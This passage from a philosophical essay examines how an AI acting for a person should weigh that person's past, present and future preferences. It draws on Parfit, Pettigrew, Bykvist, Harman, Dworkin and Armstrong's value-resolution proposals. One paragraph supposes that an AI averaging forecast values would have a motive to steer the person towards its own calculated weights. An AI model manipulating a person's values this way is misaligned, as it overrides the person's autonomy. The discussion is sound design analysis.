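If all times count equally, a preference's weight depends on how many years the person holds it, as well as how strong it is. If Blandine wanted to be a musician for eight years and will want to be a physicist for fifty, the preference for physics counts for more unless the earlier wish was far stronger. If Fernando has cared about charity since he was twenty-five, will go on caring until he retires at sixty-five, and dies at eighty-five, his preference for charity is counted for forty years and his later preference for twenty. Bill has had his new wish for only a few hours, which add little weight.

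Under the distance rule, the result depends on how we measure distance. The Blandine of three weeks ago shares nearly all her memories with the Blandine who is choosing, so she is closer in memory than any sixty-year-old physicist, though much further away in values. Bill at the end of his life is likewise close in memory to Bill a month earlier but far from him in values.

The equal-times rule and the concurrence rule both seem to give the wrong answer in some cases. Pettigrew describes Brenda, another lifelong atheist, who finds God while looking at Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican. On the way home she has a car accident, and as she lies dying she asks for a priest. Almost everyone would think she may have one, yet under the equal-times rule decades of atheism would outweigh a few days of faith. The concurrence rule gives too much weight to future preferences. It treats Fernando's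 present ideals as irrelevant to what happens to his pension, and it ignores people's wishes about what happens after they die, because they will no longer hold those wishes then.

### If reasons can depend on the person, why not on the time?

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* contains the best-known argument for the present-only rule. Parfit was arguing against the self-interest theory, according to which each of us has most reason to make our own life go as well as possible, and every part of that life matters equally.

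1. A reason for one person need not be a reason for anyone else. Self-interest theorists need this premise, because otherwise they can't explain why Fernando should care more about his own old age than about a stranger's.
2. Whoever decides does so at some particular time. When Fernando asks "What should I do now?", the word "I" picks him out from other people and the word "now" picks out one moment from the rest of his life.
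3. If reasons can be relative to the person who is deciding, they can also be relative to the time of the decision, unless someone can point to a difference between people and times that matters here.
4. So a reason that Fernando will have at sixty-five need not be a reason for him at forty-five.

If the argument works, self-interest theorists can't consistently favour one person while treating all times equally. They could reject the first premise and care equally about everyone at every time, or accept the conclusion and care about whatever matters to this person now. Parfit thought we could still criticise great imprudence, such as neglecting one's old age, as morally wrong, much as we criticise harm to others. He also thought some present desires might be irrational in themselves.

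Henry Sidgwick had raised a similar question a century earlier. *Prudence and Perdurance* quotes him asking why, if the self is only a series of connected feelings, one part of the series should care about another part any more than about somebody else's series. The paper gives the example of Jeremy, who at thirteen doesn't care at all what happens to him at eighty-nine. If his reasons come only from what he wants, he seems to have no reason to look after his eighty-nine-year-old self.

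Defenders of temporal neutrality, the view that the mere timing of a benefit or harm makes no difference to its importance, mostly attack the third premise. David Brink replies that a person is compensated for a sacrifice when she benefits from it later, but not when someone else does. If Anna goes to the dentist today to avoid toothache next year, she gets the benefit herself. If she gives up her afternoon to spare a stranger toothache, the stranger's relief doesn't compensate her. Brink concludes that it is not arbitrary to let reasons vary between people while keeping them constant across one person's life.

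Thomas Nagel had defended neutrality differently, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Someone who knows she will need to speak Italian in six weeks has a reason to start learning today, even if she has no desire to learn it yet. Nagel argued that she could deny this only by treating the later time as less real than the present, as if it weren't also part of her life.

These replies are convincing about toothache and Italian. They are weaker in Fernando's case because he doesn't regard his children's larger inheritance as compensation for the charity's loss. His older self will be pleased, but the present Fernando thinks he will be pleased about the wrong thing. Both replies support neutrality about well-being. A builder who accepts that neutrality could still doubt whether every preference a person will ever have deserves the same weight. The two questions are the same only if well-being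 consists in getting what one prefers.

*Prudence and Perdurance* tries to show that even someone whose reasons all come from her desires has some reason to promote the well-being of each of her later selves. The principle is deliberately modest, since other reasons can outweigh this one and a person can satisfy the requirement by improving a later self's life in only one respect. So even if she must give a later self some weight, it does not follow that she must give that self as much weight as her present self.

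Neutralists have more difficulty with the past than with the future. Parfit imagines waking in hospital, unable to remember whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope they had already had the ten hours, although a neutral person would hope for the one. *Prudence and Perdurance* notes that most philosophers think it irrational to care less about the distant future than about the near future, but many think it permissible, or even obligatory, to care more about the future than about the past. Tom Dougherty has argued against this second bias with a case in which someone who cares only about future pain, and who dislikes risk, accepts two offers that together guarantee her more pain than if she had refused both.

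Nobody can go back and relieve a past pain, but we can still satisfy past preferences. *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018) cites several philosophers who have explored the idea that when we do, the benefit falls in the past. On this view, if Blandine joined the band, her earlier selves' lives would have gone better, even though nothing in those years would have felt different.

Viganò thinks the present and future selves have equal moral standing, but she doesn't add up their scores. In her theory, each self has a right to pursue its own principles, and the earlier self must preserve what any later self would need to do this, such as health, education and an adequate income. A young athlete may devote herself to her sport, but she should also get a general education in case she later wants another career. Fernando could probably sign, since 90% of a pension leaves his retired self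 free to live by his own values. A builder could apply this principle while knowing little about what Anna will want at seventy. But it rules out only choices that would leave a later self unable to pursue its principles, so it doesn't help to decide between the many choices that would leave both of Anna's selves able to live as they wished.

### Preferences that a person has given up

Richard Brandt thought it strange for anyone to base a decision partly on what they wanted ten years ago. Most examples that come to mind support him. Hare, who wanted to be an engine driver as a small boy, asks whether a classics graduate about to start a doctorate should give that ambition any weight if offered the job, and few people would say yes.

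Brandt credited Parfit and James Griffin with raising the deathbed case as a possible counterexample. He replied that we could ignore Bill's wish for a priest because it is not an "ideal" desire. Pettigrew points out that if Bill's past values have no weight because they are past, and his present values have none because they aren't ideal, then any choice is as good as any other.

Pettigrew thinks instead that Bill's values, unlike Brenda's, have not changed. On this view, Bill is still an atheist who cares more about integrity than comfort, but terror keeps him from acting on his values as he usually would. Economists often treat temptation as a brief change of preference, but that doesn't explain why tempted people feel torn, since someone whose preferences had really changed would simply act on the new ones. If Bill is only tempted, even the present-only rule supports refusing the priest,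 so the case is no evidence that past values matter.

This is a plausible account of many deathbeds, but it is difficult for a builder to apply. Bill and Brenda behave in the same way, so the builder would have to know whether each of them feels a conflict, and a frightened convert might feel one too.

Pettigrew argues for giving weight to past preferences by comparing a person's past selves to a grandmother. Roshni's grandmother, who has just died, worked long hours to pay for her daughter's schooling, and later put aside her painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni leans slightly against going to university, but decides to go because she knows her grandmother wanted her to. We wouldn't say she was mistaken to count the wishes of someone who no longer exists. Blandine's earlier selves also made sacrifices. They practised and studied while their friends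 were out enjoying themselves, and without that work she would have no university place to accept. So it is reasonable, he argues, for her to give their wishes some weight too.

An obvious objection is that Roshni's grandmother died still believing in education, whereas Blandine abandoned music herself. Pettigrew answers that we should think of Blandine as a group whose members are her selves at different times. The musical selves never gave up music but valued it for as long as they existed, as the grandmother valued education. He adds that the objection appeals to us because we tend to think of a change of values as a discovery. If Blandine had learned that physics was objectively more worthwhile, she would already have taken her old opinion into account. But if there is no such fact, her old values were not a mistake that she has corrected.

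So far the argument shows only that Blandine may count her past preferences. Pettigrew also argues that she sometimes must, because a self who has justly benefited from an earlier self's sacrifices owes that self's preferences at least some minimum weight. A larger sacrifice strengthens this obligation and raises the minimum. The obligation is weaker if the later self did not seek the benefit and couldn't refuse it. To stop people from creating obligations by doing unwanted favours, he adds that an action is a sacrifice only if the person doing it expects no compensation and would receive none even if their intentions were fulfilled.

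That last condition undermines the example. Blandine practised in order to become a musician, and would have become one if her intention had been fulfilled. By this definition she was making an investment, so the later Blandine owes her nothing. Pettigrew gets the obligation by supposing that she worked so that her later self would be in a strong position to choose, whatever that self wanted. But if that was her aim, she would hardly mind her later self choosing physics. The principle therefore applies less clearly the more strongly a past self wanted a particular outcome.

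The weaker claim still holds, and a builder can use it without a theory of obligation. If Blandine now feels that she owes something to the years she spent practising, that feeling is one of her present preferences and belongs in her utility function. If she doesn't feel this, the builder would need a reason to overrule her, and the analogy with a grandmother seems too weak to provide one.

### Caring less about distant selves

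The distance rule also reduces the weight of future selves, which matches how people behave. Most of us would rather have chocolate today than the same chocolate next month. This may be partly because we might not live to enjoy it, but Pettigrew shows that this can't explain much. Someone who enjoys two blocks of chocolate twice as much as one might still prefer one block today to two in a week. If the risk of dying were her only reason, she would have to think she had at least an even chance of dying within the week.

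Parfit offered a better justification for discounting later benefits. Anna shares more memories, beliefs and hopes with the woman she will be tomorrow than with the woman she will be in thirty years. She may care more about the selves to whom she is more strongly connected, just as she may care more about a close friend than about a stranger. She discounts later benefits because she is less connected to the self who will receive them, and these connections usually weaken with time.

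Arif Ahmed objected that a person who discounts like this will predictably reverse her choices. Some of our mental states fade within minutes and others last for decades. Anna's connection with her later selves therefore weakens a good deal during the next hour, but hardly at all during an hour a year from now.

Suppose the strength of the connection is 0.9 after a minute, 0.6 after an hour, 0.300 after a year and a minute, and 0.299 after a year and an hour. Anna is due to receive five blocks of chocolate in a year and a minute, and can exchange them for six blocks in a year and an hour. Today the five blocks are worth 5 × 0.300 = 1.5 to her and the six are worth 6 × 0.299 = 1.794, so she pays a penny for the exchange. A year later, if her connections fade at the same speed as before, the five blocks are worth 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and the six are worth 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. She pays another penny to change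 back, so she has spent two pence and still gets the original five blocks.

If she uses the same discounting rule at every date, she can avoid such losses only by discounting exponentially, so that each extra hour of delay reduces a benefit's value by the same proportion. Memory doesn't fade exponentially, and Ahmed concluded that Parfit's kind of discounting is irrational.

Pettigrew disputes Ahmed's assumption that a rational person's discounting must look the same from every date. The day Anna's first child is born will stay with her much longer than an ordinary Friday, so she has good reason to feel closer to the next day's self after the birth than after the Friday. But he accepts that Anna would be exploitable during a long run of ordinary days. Anyone whose preferences switch for any reason would be exploitable too. For example, if Fernando could join or leave the charity scheme for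 a small fee, he would pay to join at forty-five and pay again to leave at sixty-five.

Equal weights that never change would prevent this, but Pettigrew thinks they would alienate people from their own decisions. Fernando would have to give a self who shares few of his memories or values as much weight as his present self, and the resulting instructions would feel like somebody else's.

His main answer is that being exploitable doesn't make a person irrational. Someone who will lose money if she meets a particular pair of offers has no special reason to expect those offers, and no other set of preferences would serve her better whatever offers she met. A similar argument about beliefs can succeed, because we can use one utility function to measure how well different sets of beliefs would do on average across all possible bets. When preferences change, we have no fixed function to measure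 with. For example, if we judge Fernando's two fees by his values at forty-five, his mistake was leaving, but by his values at sixty-five it was joining.

This seems right about Fernando, but someone building an AI to act for him should worry about exploitation more than he does. If the AI recalculated his utility function every morning from that day's point of view, it would eventually start undoing arrangements it had spent resources on, even if nobody tricked it. The builder could prevent this by fixing the weights on his past, present and future preferences once, but would then have to choose which day to fix them.

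Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who tries to bind his future self. He will inherit vast estates and, as a socialist, wants to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will do this automatically. Because he expects to lose his ideals, he arranges that only his wife can revoke the document, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. Years later, he asks her to revoke it. Normally the person to whom we made a promise can release us from it. But Parfit thinks the wife may reasonably feel that her middle-aged husband can't release her from a promise she made to the young man, because he has become someone else in the way that matters here.

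The present-only rule doesn't help her, because it supports the document when her husband signs it and its cancellation when he inherits. Pettigrew takes the case as evidence that shared values are part of what connects one self to another. Other things being equal, we should give more weight to selves whose values are closer to our own, at least on matters relevant to the decision.

Pettigrew uses this to explain why Fernando should sign. Suppose Fernando now scores the charity plan at 10 and giving everything to his children at 4, while his retired self will score them at 2 and 12. If his present self has a weight of 1 and his retired self a weight of ½, the charity plan totals 10 + 1 = 11 and giving everything to his children totals 4 + 6 = 10, so he signs. But suppose his retired self will be fanatical and score giving everything to his children at 62. With the same weights, that option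 totals 35 and the charity plan still totals 11. Pettigrew thinks a future self shouldn't get its way merely by becoming more extreme, and it won't if its weight falls as its values move away from Fernando's present ones.

The same formula protects bad values as well as good ones. A young nobleman who despises the peasants might expect to grow more generous with age and make his wife promise never to let him give the land away. His later self is just as far from him in values as the conservative was from the socialist, yet few of us would want his wife to refuse when he asks for her help. If our reactions to the two cases differ, the original case probably appeals to us largely because we sympathize with the young man's politics. Pettigrew allows that we might give no weight to morally impermissible values, and he presents closeness of values as something to consider when setting weights,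 without suggesting that rationality requires it. A builder who adopts his suggestion would still have to decide, by some standard other than Anna's preferences, which of her possible changes would be improvements.

### Advance directives and dementia

Doctors and families face the conflict between earlier and later selves when someone with dementia has left written instructions. In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She had lost most of her memory, but she enjoyed her days, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asked readers to suppose that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. In his example, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

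Dworkin thought Margo's doctors should respect the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or food, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life as a whole has gone as it should. Margo can still enjoy experiences, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so the last view she formed still counts. If she had wanted not to end her life in dependence and confusion, keeping her alive makes her life worse by her own standards, however cheerful she is.

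Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Dworkin had exaggerated how much people care about the overall shape of their lives, since many take life as it comes. She added that people who sign advance directives know little about what dementia will be like for them and, unlike other patients, will never be able to reconsider their decision after experiencing the illness. She would let the doctors treat Margo, because Margo as she is now has an interest in going on living.

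Part of this disagreement is about whether Margo correctly predicted how she would feel. If she signed because she imagined years of misery, she made the mistake that healthy people may make about dialysis, and her contentment removes her reason for refusing treatment. But she might have written that she did not want to live like that even if she was happy. Parfit would call this a desire that is not conditional on its own persistence, and her present mood does not show that it rested on an error.

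Under the concurrence rule, the doctors should give her the antibiotics. Equal weighting would favour following the document, since she was competent for decades, although her present wish to live might outweigh those years if it is strong enough. The distance rule favours the document on the day she signs it but very likely favours treatment when she needs the antibiotics, because dementia destroys many of the memories and beliefs that connected her with her earlier self.

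In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on the euthanasia of a seventy-four-year-old woman with severe Alzheimer's disease. She had earlier written that she wanted euthanasia, but only when she herself thought the time was right. In the nursing home she sometimes said she wanted to die, and at other times that it was too soon. In 2016 a doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her and then ended her life. A court in The Hague cleared the doctor of wrongdoing in 2019. The Supreme Court agreed that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient who can no longer express her will because of advanced dementia, provided the request covers that situation and the doctor meets the other conditions of Dutch law, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must also watch for behaviour or remarks which suggest that the request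 no longer fits the patient's situation.

The ruling lets an earlier preference count after the person can no longer confirm it, as Dworkin wanted. But a contented patient like Margo would not meet the suffering condition, so Dutch doctors could not end her life based on her document. The court gave weight to both selves by requiring a request from the earlier one and suffering in the later one. That works as a safeguard because a doctor who is unsure can decline to act. An AI with one utility function for Margo has no such neutral option when she catches pneumonia, because whether or not it treats her, it favors one self over the other.

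### Armstrong's choice of time

Armstrong has proposed two ways for an AI to handle changing preferences. In the 2018 design, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, the AI estimates how much weight the person will give to each value in the future and uses the average, discounting later days. It considers only futures in which the person has developed an opinion on the matter naturally, without undue influence from the AI.

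He intended this partly as a way to correct errors. Suppose a man considers himself disciplined and is determined to become slim. The AI foresees that he will find dieting unpleasant, soon give up, and then take a more forgiving view of his weaknesses, so it gives slimness a low weight from the start. That may save him some misery. But an AI that reasoned this way would also treat the nobleman's future loss of his ideals as a reason to start ignoring them while he still held them, and Fernando's AI would give charity less weight while he still cared about it. A wish to stay faithful to an ideal is a meta-preference, and it would have to be strong to offset the forecast.

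Armstrong noticed another problem with the average. If Anna is equally likely to end up giving something a weight of 1 (caring about it completely) or 0 (not caring at all), the AI will use 0.5. In either future, its priorities will differ from hers. She might reasonably want them to match, but then the AI would have a motive to steer her towards the weight it had already calculated. He saw no difficulty in granting her wish to grow morally, unless she also wants the AI to follow whatever values she ends up with.

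His 2019 research agenda instead uses a snapshot at a time *t*, so later changes that the AI foresees do not count unless the person at *t* cares about them. This resembles the present-only rule, except that *t* stays fixed. If *t* is Fernando's forty-fifth birthday, the AI will send the money to charity when he retires, over his objections. Margo's document counts in full if *t* falls before her diagnosis, but for almost nothing if *t* falls during her time in the nursing home. The design removes the exploitation problem, but the outcome now depends on which date the builder chooses.

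Armstrong also has to decide how long the snapshot should last. A very short period may capture a passing urge. If the AI examines Anna only at nine in the evening, her function will include her desire for the cake and very little of her wish to lose weight. A long period covers several moods but gives her preferences time to change. A twenty-year snapshot would include both her wish to live abroad and her wish to live near her parents. A few weeks seems a reasonable compromise, since hunger, tiredness and temper come and go many times in that period, while few people change their ideals that quickly.

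But people's answers are unsteady even over a few weeks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 choices each over as much as two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the features reordered and the patients sometimes swapped on the screen. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check.

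On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less so when the features were more evenly balanced. People who took more features into account were less consistent, and those who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent.

These figures alone don't show that anyone changed their mind. Someone who saw the same choice ten times and picked patient A the first five times and patient B the last five would get the same consistency score as someone who alternated. To look for real change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and measured how well the models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Random answering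 would also reduce agreement, but by no more after a week than after a day, so this small effect is better evidence that people changed their minds.

The researchers then divided people according to whether their answers and their models were steady. The two largest groups were the 147 people who were steady in both and the 153 who were unsteady in both. People in the second group kept changing how much importance they gave to each feature. Computer models that learned from each person's own choices had a higher error rate for this group, by about 16 percentage points in one case, and the rate usually rose over time.

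Keswani and colleagues want an AI to follow legitimate changes in a person's preferences, such as those that come from reflection, and to ignore changes caused by tiredness or wandering attention. They couldn't reliably tell these apart for any individual. People whose models were simple often relied on fewer and fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taking shortcuts, or have worked out what mattered to them. Either explanation would produce the same choices, so the researchers suggest also asking people for their reasons.

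The study covers only a couple of weeks, and its participants were members of the public deciding about imaginary patients, so we can't infer from it how fast people's ideals change. But it is relevant to Armstrong's decision to record a person's first reaction to each question, before further questions can influence her. If the participants were getting tired, he is right to prefer the early answers, but if they were working out what they thought, the later answers are the better record and his method would discard them.

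## Preferences created by a choice or by outside influence

Fernando will stop caring about charity whether or not he joins his pension scheme. Other preferences are choice-dependent, meaning a person will have them only if she chooses a certain option. A builder can't list all of Anna's future selves and weigh their preferences, because some will exist only if she marries, changes career or has a child.

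### Bykvist's rule

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who is considering marriage. If Anna marries, she will prefer to be single, and if she stays single, she will prefer to be married. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), he explains how this could happen. Marriage would give her perfectionist ideas that her own marriage couldn't live up to, while a single Anna would be less exacting. He represents such cases with numbers. A positive number means that she favours a life, a negative number that she dislikes it, and zero that she is neutral. These numbers fit Anna's case:

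| | Her rating of married life | Her rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Suppose a person would rate the other of two lives higher, whichever one she led. If her preferences determine which life is better for her, the answer seems to depend on which one she leads.

With a small change to the first row, Bykvist derives a contradiction. Suppose that a married Anna would be neutral about married life (0) and would dislike single life (−2). She now prefers marriage whatever she does. Consider two principles that both look natural:

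- A life is good for Anna exactly when she would favour it while leading it.
- If Anna would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, that life is better for her.

The first principle implies that single life is good for Anna, because single Anna rates it at 6, and that married life is not good for her, because married Anna rates it at 0. A life that isn't good for her can't be better than one that is, so married life can't be better than single life. But the second principle implies that it is. The argument uses only the order of the numbers within each row and whether they are above zero, so we don't have to compare how strongly the two possible Annas feel.

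Bykvist gives up the second principle, which also causes problems in other cases. Suppose Anna could lead any of three lives. If she led the first, she would rank the third best, then the first, then the second. If she led the second, she would rank the first best, then the second, then the third. If she led the third, she would rank the second best, then the third, then the first. The first life then beats the second, because Anna would prefer it whichever of the two she led. In the same way, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. No utility function can represent this cycle, even though each of the three rankings is consistent.

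His own rule is to compare how much Anna would favour each life if she were leading it. The comparison leaves out what each Anna thinks of the life she isn't leading. Married Anna gives married life −2 and single Anna gives single life 6, so single life is better for her. The change to the first row doesn't affect the result, since 0 is still less than 6.

He compares this with two other ways of getting a single answer. The first uses the preferences Anna actually has, but these can depend on what she chooses. If a philosopher must choose between a post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life she picks, then Oxford is best for her only if she goes there. She would have to know what she will do before she could work out what to do. The second adds up how all the possible selves rate each life, but this can give the same total to a life Anna would hate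 and a life she would love. That happens if one self would rate both lives at −20 and the other would rate both at 20.

The rule requires some comparison between selves. If zero means "neutral" on each self's scale, a life that Anna would favour ranks above one that she would dislike. If she would favour both, the builder must also know whether one self's 4 is more than another's 3. Bykvist proposes to measure how strongly a self favours her life by how much she prefers it to something she is neutral about. This fixes the zero of each scale but not its unit, so the scaling problem that arose for Anna at twenty and at forty remains.

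McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, broadly accepts the rule but questions whether preferences between lives should have no weight. Someone may be satisfied with his career and still deeply regret never writing the book that would have expressed his best ideas. Bykvist answers that the regret is part of the life the person is rating. If it makes his life worse for him, his rating of that life will already be lower, and subtracting more for the regret would count it twice.

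### Two periods of the same life

Bykvist later applied the same idea to periods within a life. Moreno (2025) argues in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* that this application fails. Her example, adapted from Thomas Nagel, is a person who has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age.

| | Rating of the adventurous youth | Rating of the quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | 7 |

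Bykvist's rule counts only each self's rating of her own period, so youth gets 10 and old age gets 7. Moreno thinks this overlooks two separate questions. If we ask how well off the person is while young, we should count everything she cares about then, including the dull old age she dreads, which gives 10 − 5 = 5. If we ask how good her youth is for her as part of her whole life, we should count what both selves think of it, which gives 10 − 3 = 7. The corresponding figures for old age are 4 and 2, so both methods give the life a total of 9.

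Bykvist objects that adding up both selves' ratings of each period can hide an obvious improvement. Suppose a person's young self rates youth at −2 and old age at −4, and her old self rates them at 2 and 4. Both periods total zero, even though she disliked her life when she was young and likes it now that she is old. Moreno replies that she is better off when old, because her old self's ratings add up to 6 and her young self's to −6, even though neither period is better for her overall.

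She also suggests why Bykvist's rule seems right. A young woman who loves grapes but expects to stop liking them doesn't care whether she will have grapes at eighty. If we record a high rating for grapes in old age, it reflects only how she would feel if she had them now, so ignoring it is harmless. But if she does care what happens at eighty, leaving that out of her present well-being looks arbitrary.

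In the marriage case, only one of the two Annas will ever exist. If she stays single, there is no married Anna to be disappointed, so Bykvist is right to ignore what that Anna would have thought. Moreno's objection applies when both selves are real, as they are for Fernando. The rule resembles the concurrence rule because both ignore Fernando's present ideals.

### Police work and a novel

Aneri is choosing between a job in conservation and one in the police. Bykvist's rule, like the fixed-utility proposal, favours the police. It compares how well each job would suit the values that job would give her, which is 7 for the police and 6 for conservation, and it ignores her present values.

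Pettigrew uses the same kind of weighted sum as he did for Fernando, but here he adds Aneri's current score for each option to the score from the future self whom that option would create. Suppose Aneri now gives police work 3 and conservation 6. With equal weights, police work totals 3 + 7 = 10 and conservation totals 6 + 6 = 12, so she should choose conservation. A large enough gain in satisfaction could still make police work the better choice. This method seems better than Bykvist's for a builder whose function is supposed to represent what Aneri wants, because Bykvist's rule measures how well off she would be. She might agree that life in the police would be good for her and still not want it.

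Like Anna, Pettigrew's character Cheragh will prefer whichever option she didn't choose. She has been planning a great novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that the finished book would disappoint her, and she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are, and she will regret not writing it.

Pettigrew thinks a person can choose one option even if she will prefer the other whichever she chooses, and he has an example that makes this easy to accept. A laboratory cafeteria offers two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then serves the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and then serves the chocolate. Whichever menu you choose, you will prefer the chocolate. But with the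 first you will eat something you love, and with the second something you hate, so the first is obviously the better choice.

Cheragh should therefore compare how she would feel about her life as a disappointed novelist with how she would feel about it as a reader with an unwritten book, and add what she wants now. But literary standards differ from the effects of a pill. If writing teaches her to see faults that were there all along, her lower rating of the book is better informed. She may rate her life higher if she never writes partly because she would have learned less, and a rule that favors not writing for this reason could also favor much worse kinds of contentment.

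### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable as his model of adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox's taste changes, without his noticing, because he can't get the grapes. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is available, which he thought was compatible with autonomy.

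Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about their situation before a government programme taught them to think about it differently. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

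Suppose one of these women rated her life at 4 before the programme and −3 after it, with the same dirty water and no other improvement in her conditions. Bykvist's rule implies that she would have been better off without the programme. So the rule does reward becoming easy to please, at least when we apply it to whatever preferences people happen to have.

Bykvist assumes that preferences that aren't rational, autonomous and authentic have already been excluded, and he limits his conclusion to lives that are equally desirable by objective standards. He also rules out one easy way of raising the score. If Anna merely dislikes headaches and is neutral about their absence, she gains nothing by cultivating a wish not to have one and then satisfying it. These limits make the rule much safer, but its results then depend mostly on how someone judges which preferences are autonomous or which lives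 are equally desirable.

Excluding every adapted preference would go too far. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many of them are rational and worth satisfying. A teenager who is too short for professional basketball and comes to love running has adapted to what is possible, and nobody should correct her. Bruckner's test for whether an adapted preference is worth satisfying is whether the person endorses it. This works for the runner, who knows what basketball is like. But Nussbaum's women might have endorsed their own patience before the programme because they had little idea of what else they could expect. Their endorsement would be better evidence if they gave it after learning about the alternatives.

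### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide by imagining how they will feel afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an evening when she could work on a paper or go to the cinema. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning, and its steps are as follows.

1. If I do this, I will later prefer to have done it, and my preference will be reasonable and not the result of misleading evidence.
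2. If I can reasonably predict that I will reasonably prefer something, and I won't then be worse informed or a worse judge, I should prefer it now.
3. So I should now prefer to do this.
4. So I should do it.

Pettigrew's Deborah could use the same argument. She has decided to have a baby, but she is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk, but she will have a different child. Once she had this first child, she would love that child so much that she would be glad she hadn't waited, so the argument seems to show that she should conceive now.

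Harman rejects the second step. She argues that it seems plausible because it resembles a principle about beliefs, on which we should trust a future self who is at least as well informed as we are. The standard for a belief is always whether it is true, and the truth about a given question doesn't change while we wait. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, which can change. In one of her cases, a fourteen-year-old girl is wondering whether to have a baby. As a mother she would reasonably be glad that her child existed, even if she recognised that her life would have gone better had she waited. Before conceiving, she has no child to love, so she doesn't have that reason to prefer having the baby.

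A quicker objection is that the girl will also be glad if she waits and has a child in her twenties, so the argument supports both options. Harman agrees that this shows something is wrong with the argument, but it doesn't show which step fails. It also doesn't refute a weaker argument, that either choice is reasonable because she will be glad either way. Harman thinks that conclusion is false too.

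The girl also can't just pick the option that will leave her gladder. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and barely makes ends meet. A fifth would leave her and the others considerably worse off. Mary will be mildly glad to have been prudent if she stops at four, but she will be far more intensely glad if she has a fifth, because the thought of that child never existing will be unbearable to her. Bykvist's rule avoids the mistake of choosing by gladness, because it compares how Mary would rate each life while living it. She might rate life with four children at 7 and life with five at 5, even if she would fiercely refuse to trade once she had five.

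Harman still thinks the reasoning is good in the case of the paper. Working that evening is the better choice, and she will be glad because it is, so her gladness is evidence for it. Gladness stops being good evidence when it would come from misleading information, from attachment to a particular person, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Harman applies this to deaf adults who are glad that nobody cured them as babies. She argues that their preference is reasonable because deafness has shaped who they are, but that it doesn't follow that parents should leave a deaf baby untreated. She also claims that parents should prefer a cure, which depends on the assumption, which she calls controversial, that being deaf is worse than hearing.

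Pettigrew goes further and calls the reasoning always mistaken, because it relies on the wrong comparison. It compares the ratings that a Deborah who conceived now would give to having her own child and to having the other one. Pettigrew says we should instead compare her rating of having her own child with the rating that a Deborah who waited would give to having hers. If both ratings would be 10, Bykvist's rule produces a tie, which Pettigrew breaks with Deborah's present values. If she now rates waiting 9 and conceiving at once 1, and her present and later ratings get equal weight, waiting wins by 19 to 11.

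Pettigrew's objection is right about the calculation, but it doesn't refute Harman's more modest claim, because a preference can be useful evidence about an option without being counted in the sum used to evaluate it. Someone building an AI can therefore use predictions that a person will be glad of a choice, provided the AI checks what would make them glad.

### Experiences that one can't imagine beforehand

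All these methods assume we can say how a future self would rate her life. L. A. Paul disputes this in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Someone who has never tasted durian, a pungent tropical fruit, can't know from a description what it tastes like. Paul thinks having a child is similar, and also changes what a person cares about. If so, Anna can't put a number on being a mother by imagining it, so she has no utility to use in the calculation.

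Pettigrew replies that a woman deciding whether to have a child can treat her own future utility as one more thing she is uncertain about. She might think there is a 70% chance that she would rate motherhood at 8 and a 30% chance that she would rate it at −4. The expected value is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.4, which she can compare with the expected value of staying childless. She can base the probabilities on her own character and her friends' experiences. Paul objects that a person who decides this from other people's experience isn't deciding authentically, since she isn't projecting herself into the future and choosing who to be.

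That objection matters less to a builder, who wants a reasonable estimate and already relies on evidence that Anna hasn't considered. The quality of the evidence is a bigger worry. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that pregnancy and parenthood are beyond imagining, and argues that even if they were, a woman could decide rationally by relying on testimony. But it follows from her earlier argument, she says, that parents who report on their lives will notice that they are glad their children exist, and may take this as proof that having them was the better choice. An AI that surveyed parents to predict Anna's rating would have to ask how their lives are going, not whether they would undo the decision.

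### Nudges and later approval

A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice, such as a different default on a form. It predictably alters what people do without removing any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term, wanted nudges to leave people better off by their own judgement. The natural way to check whether a nudge has done so is to ask people afterwards.

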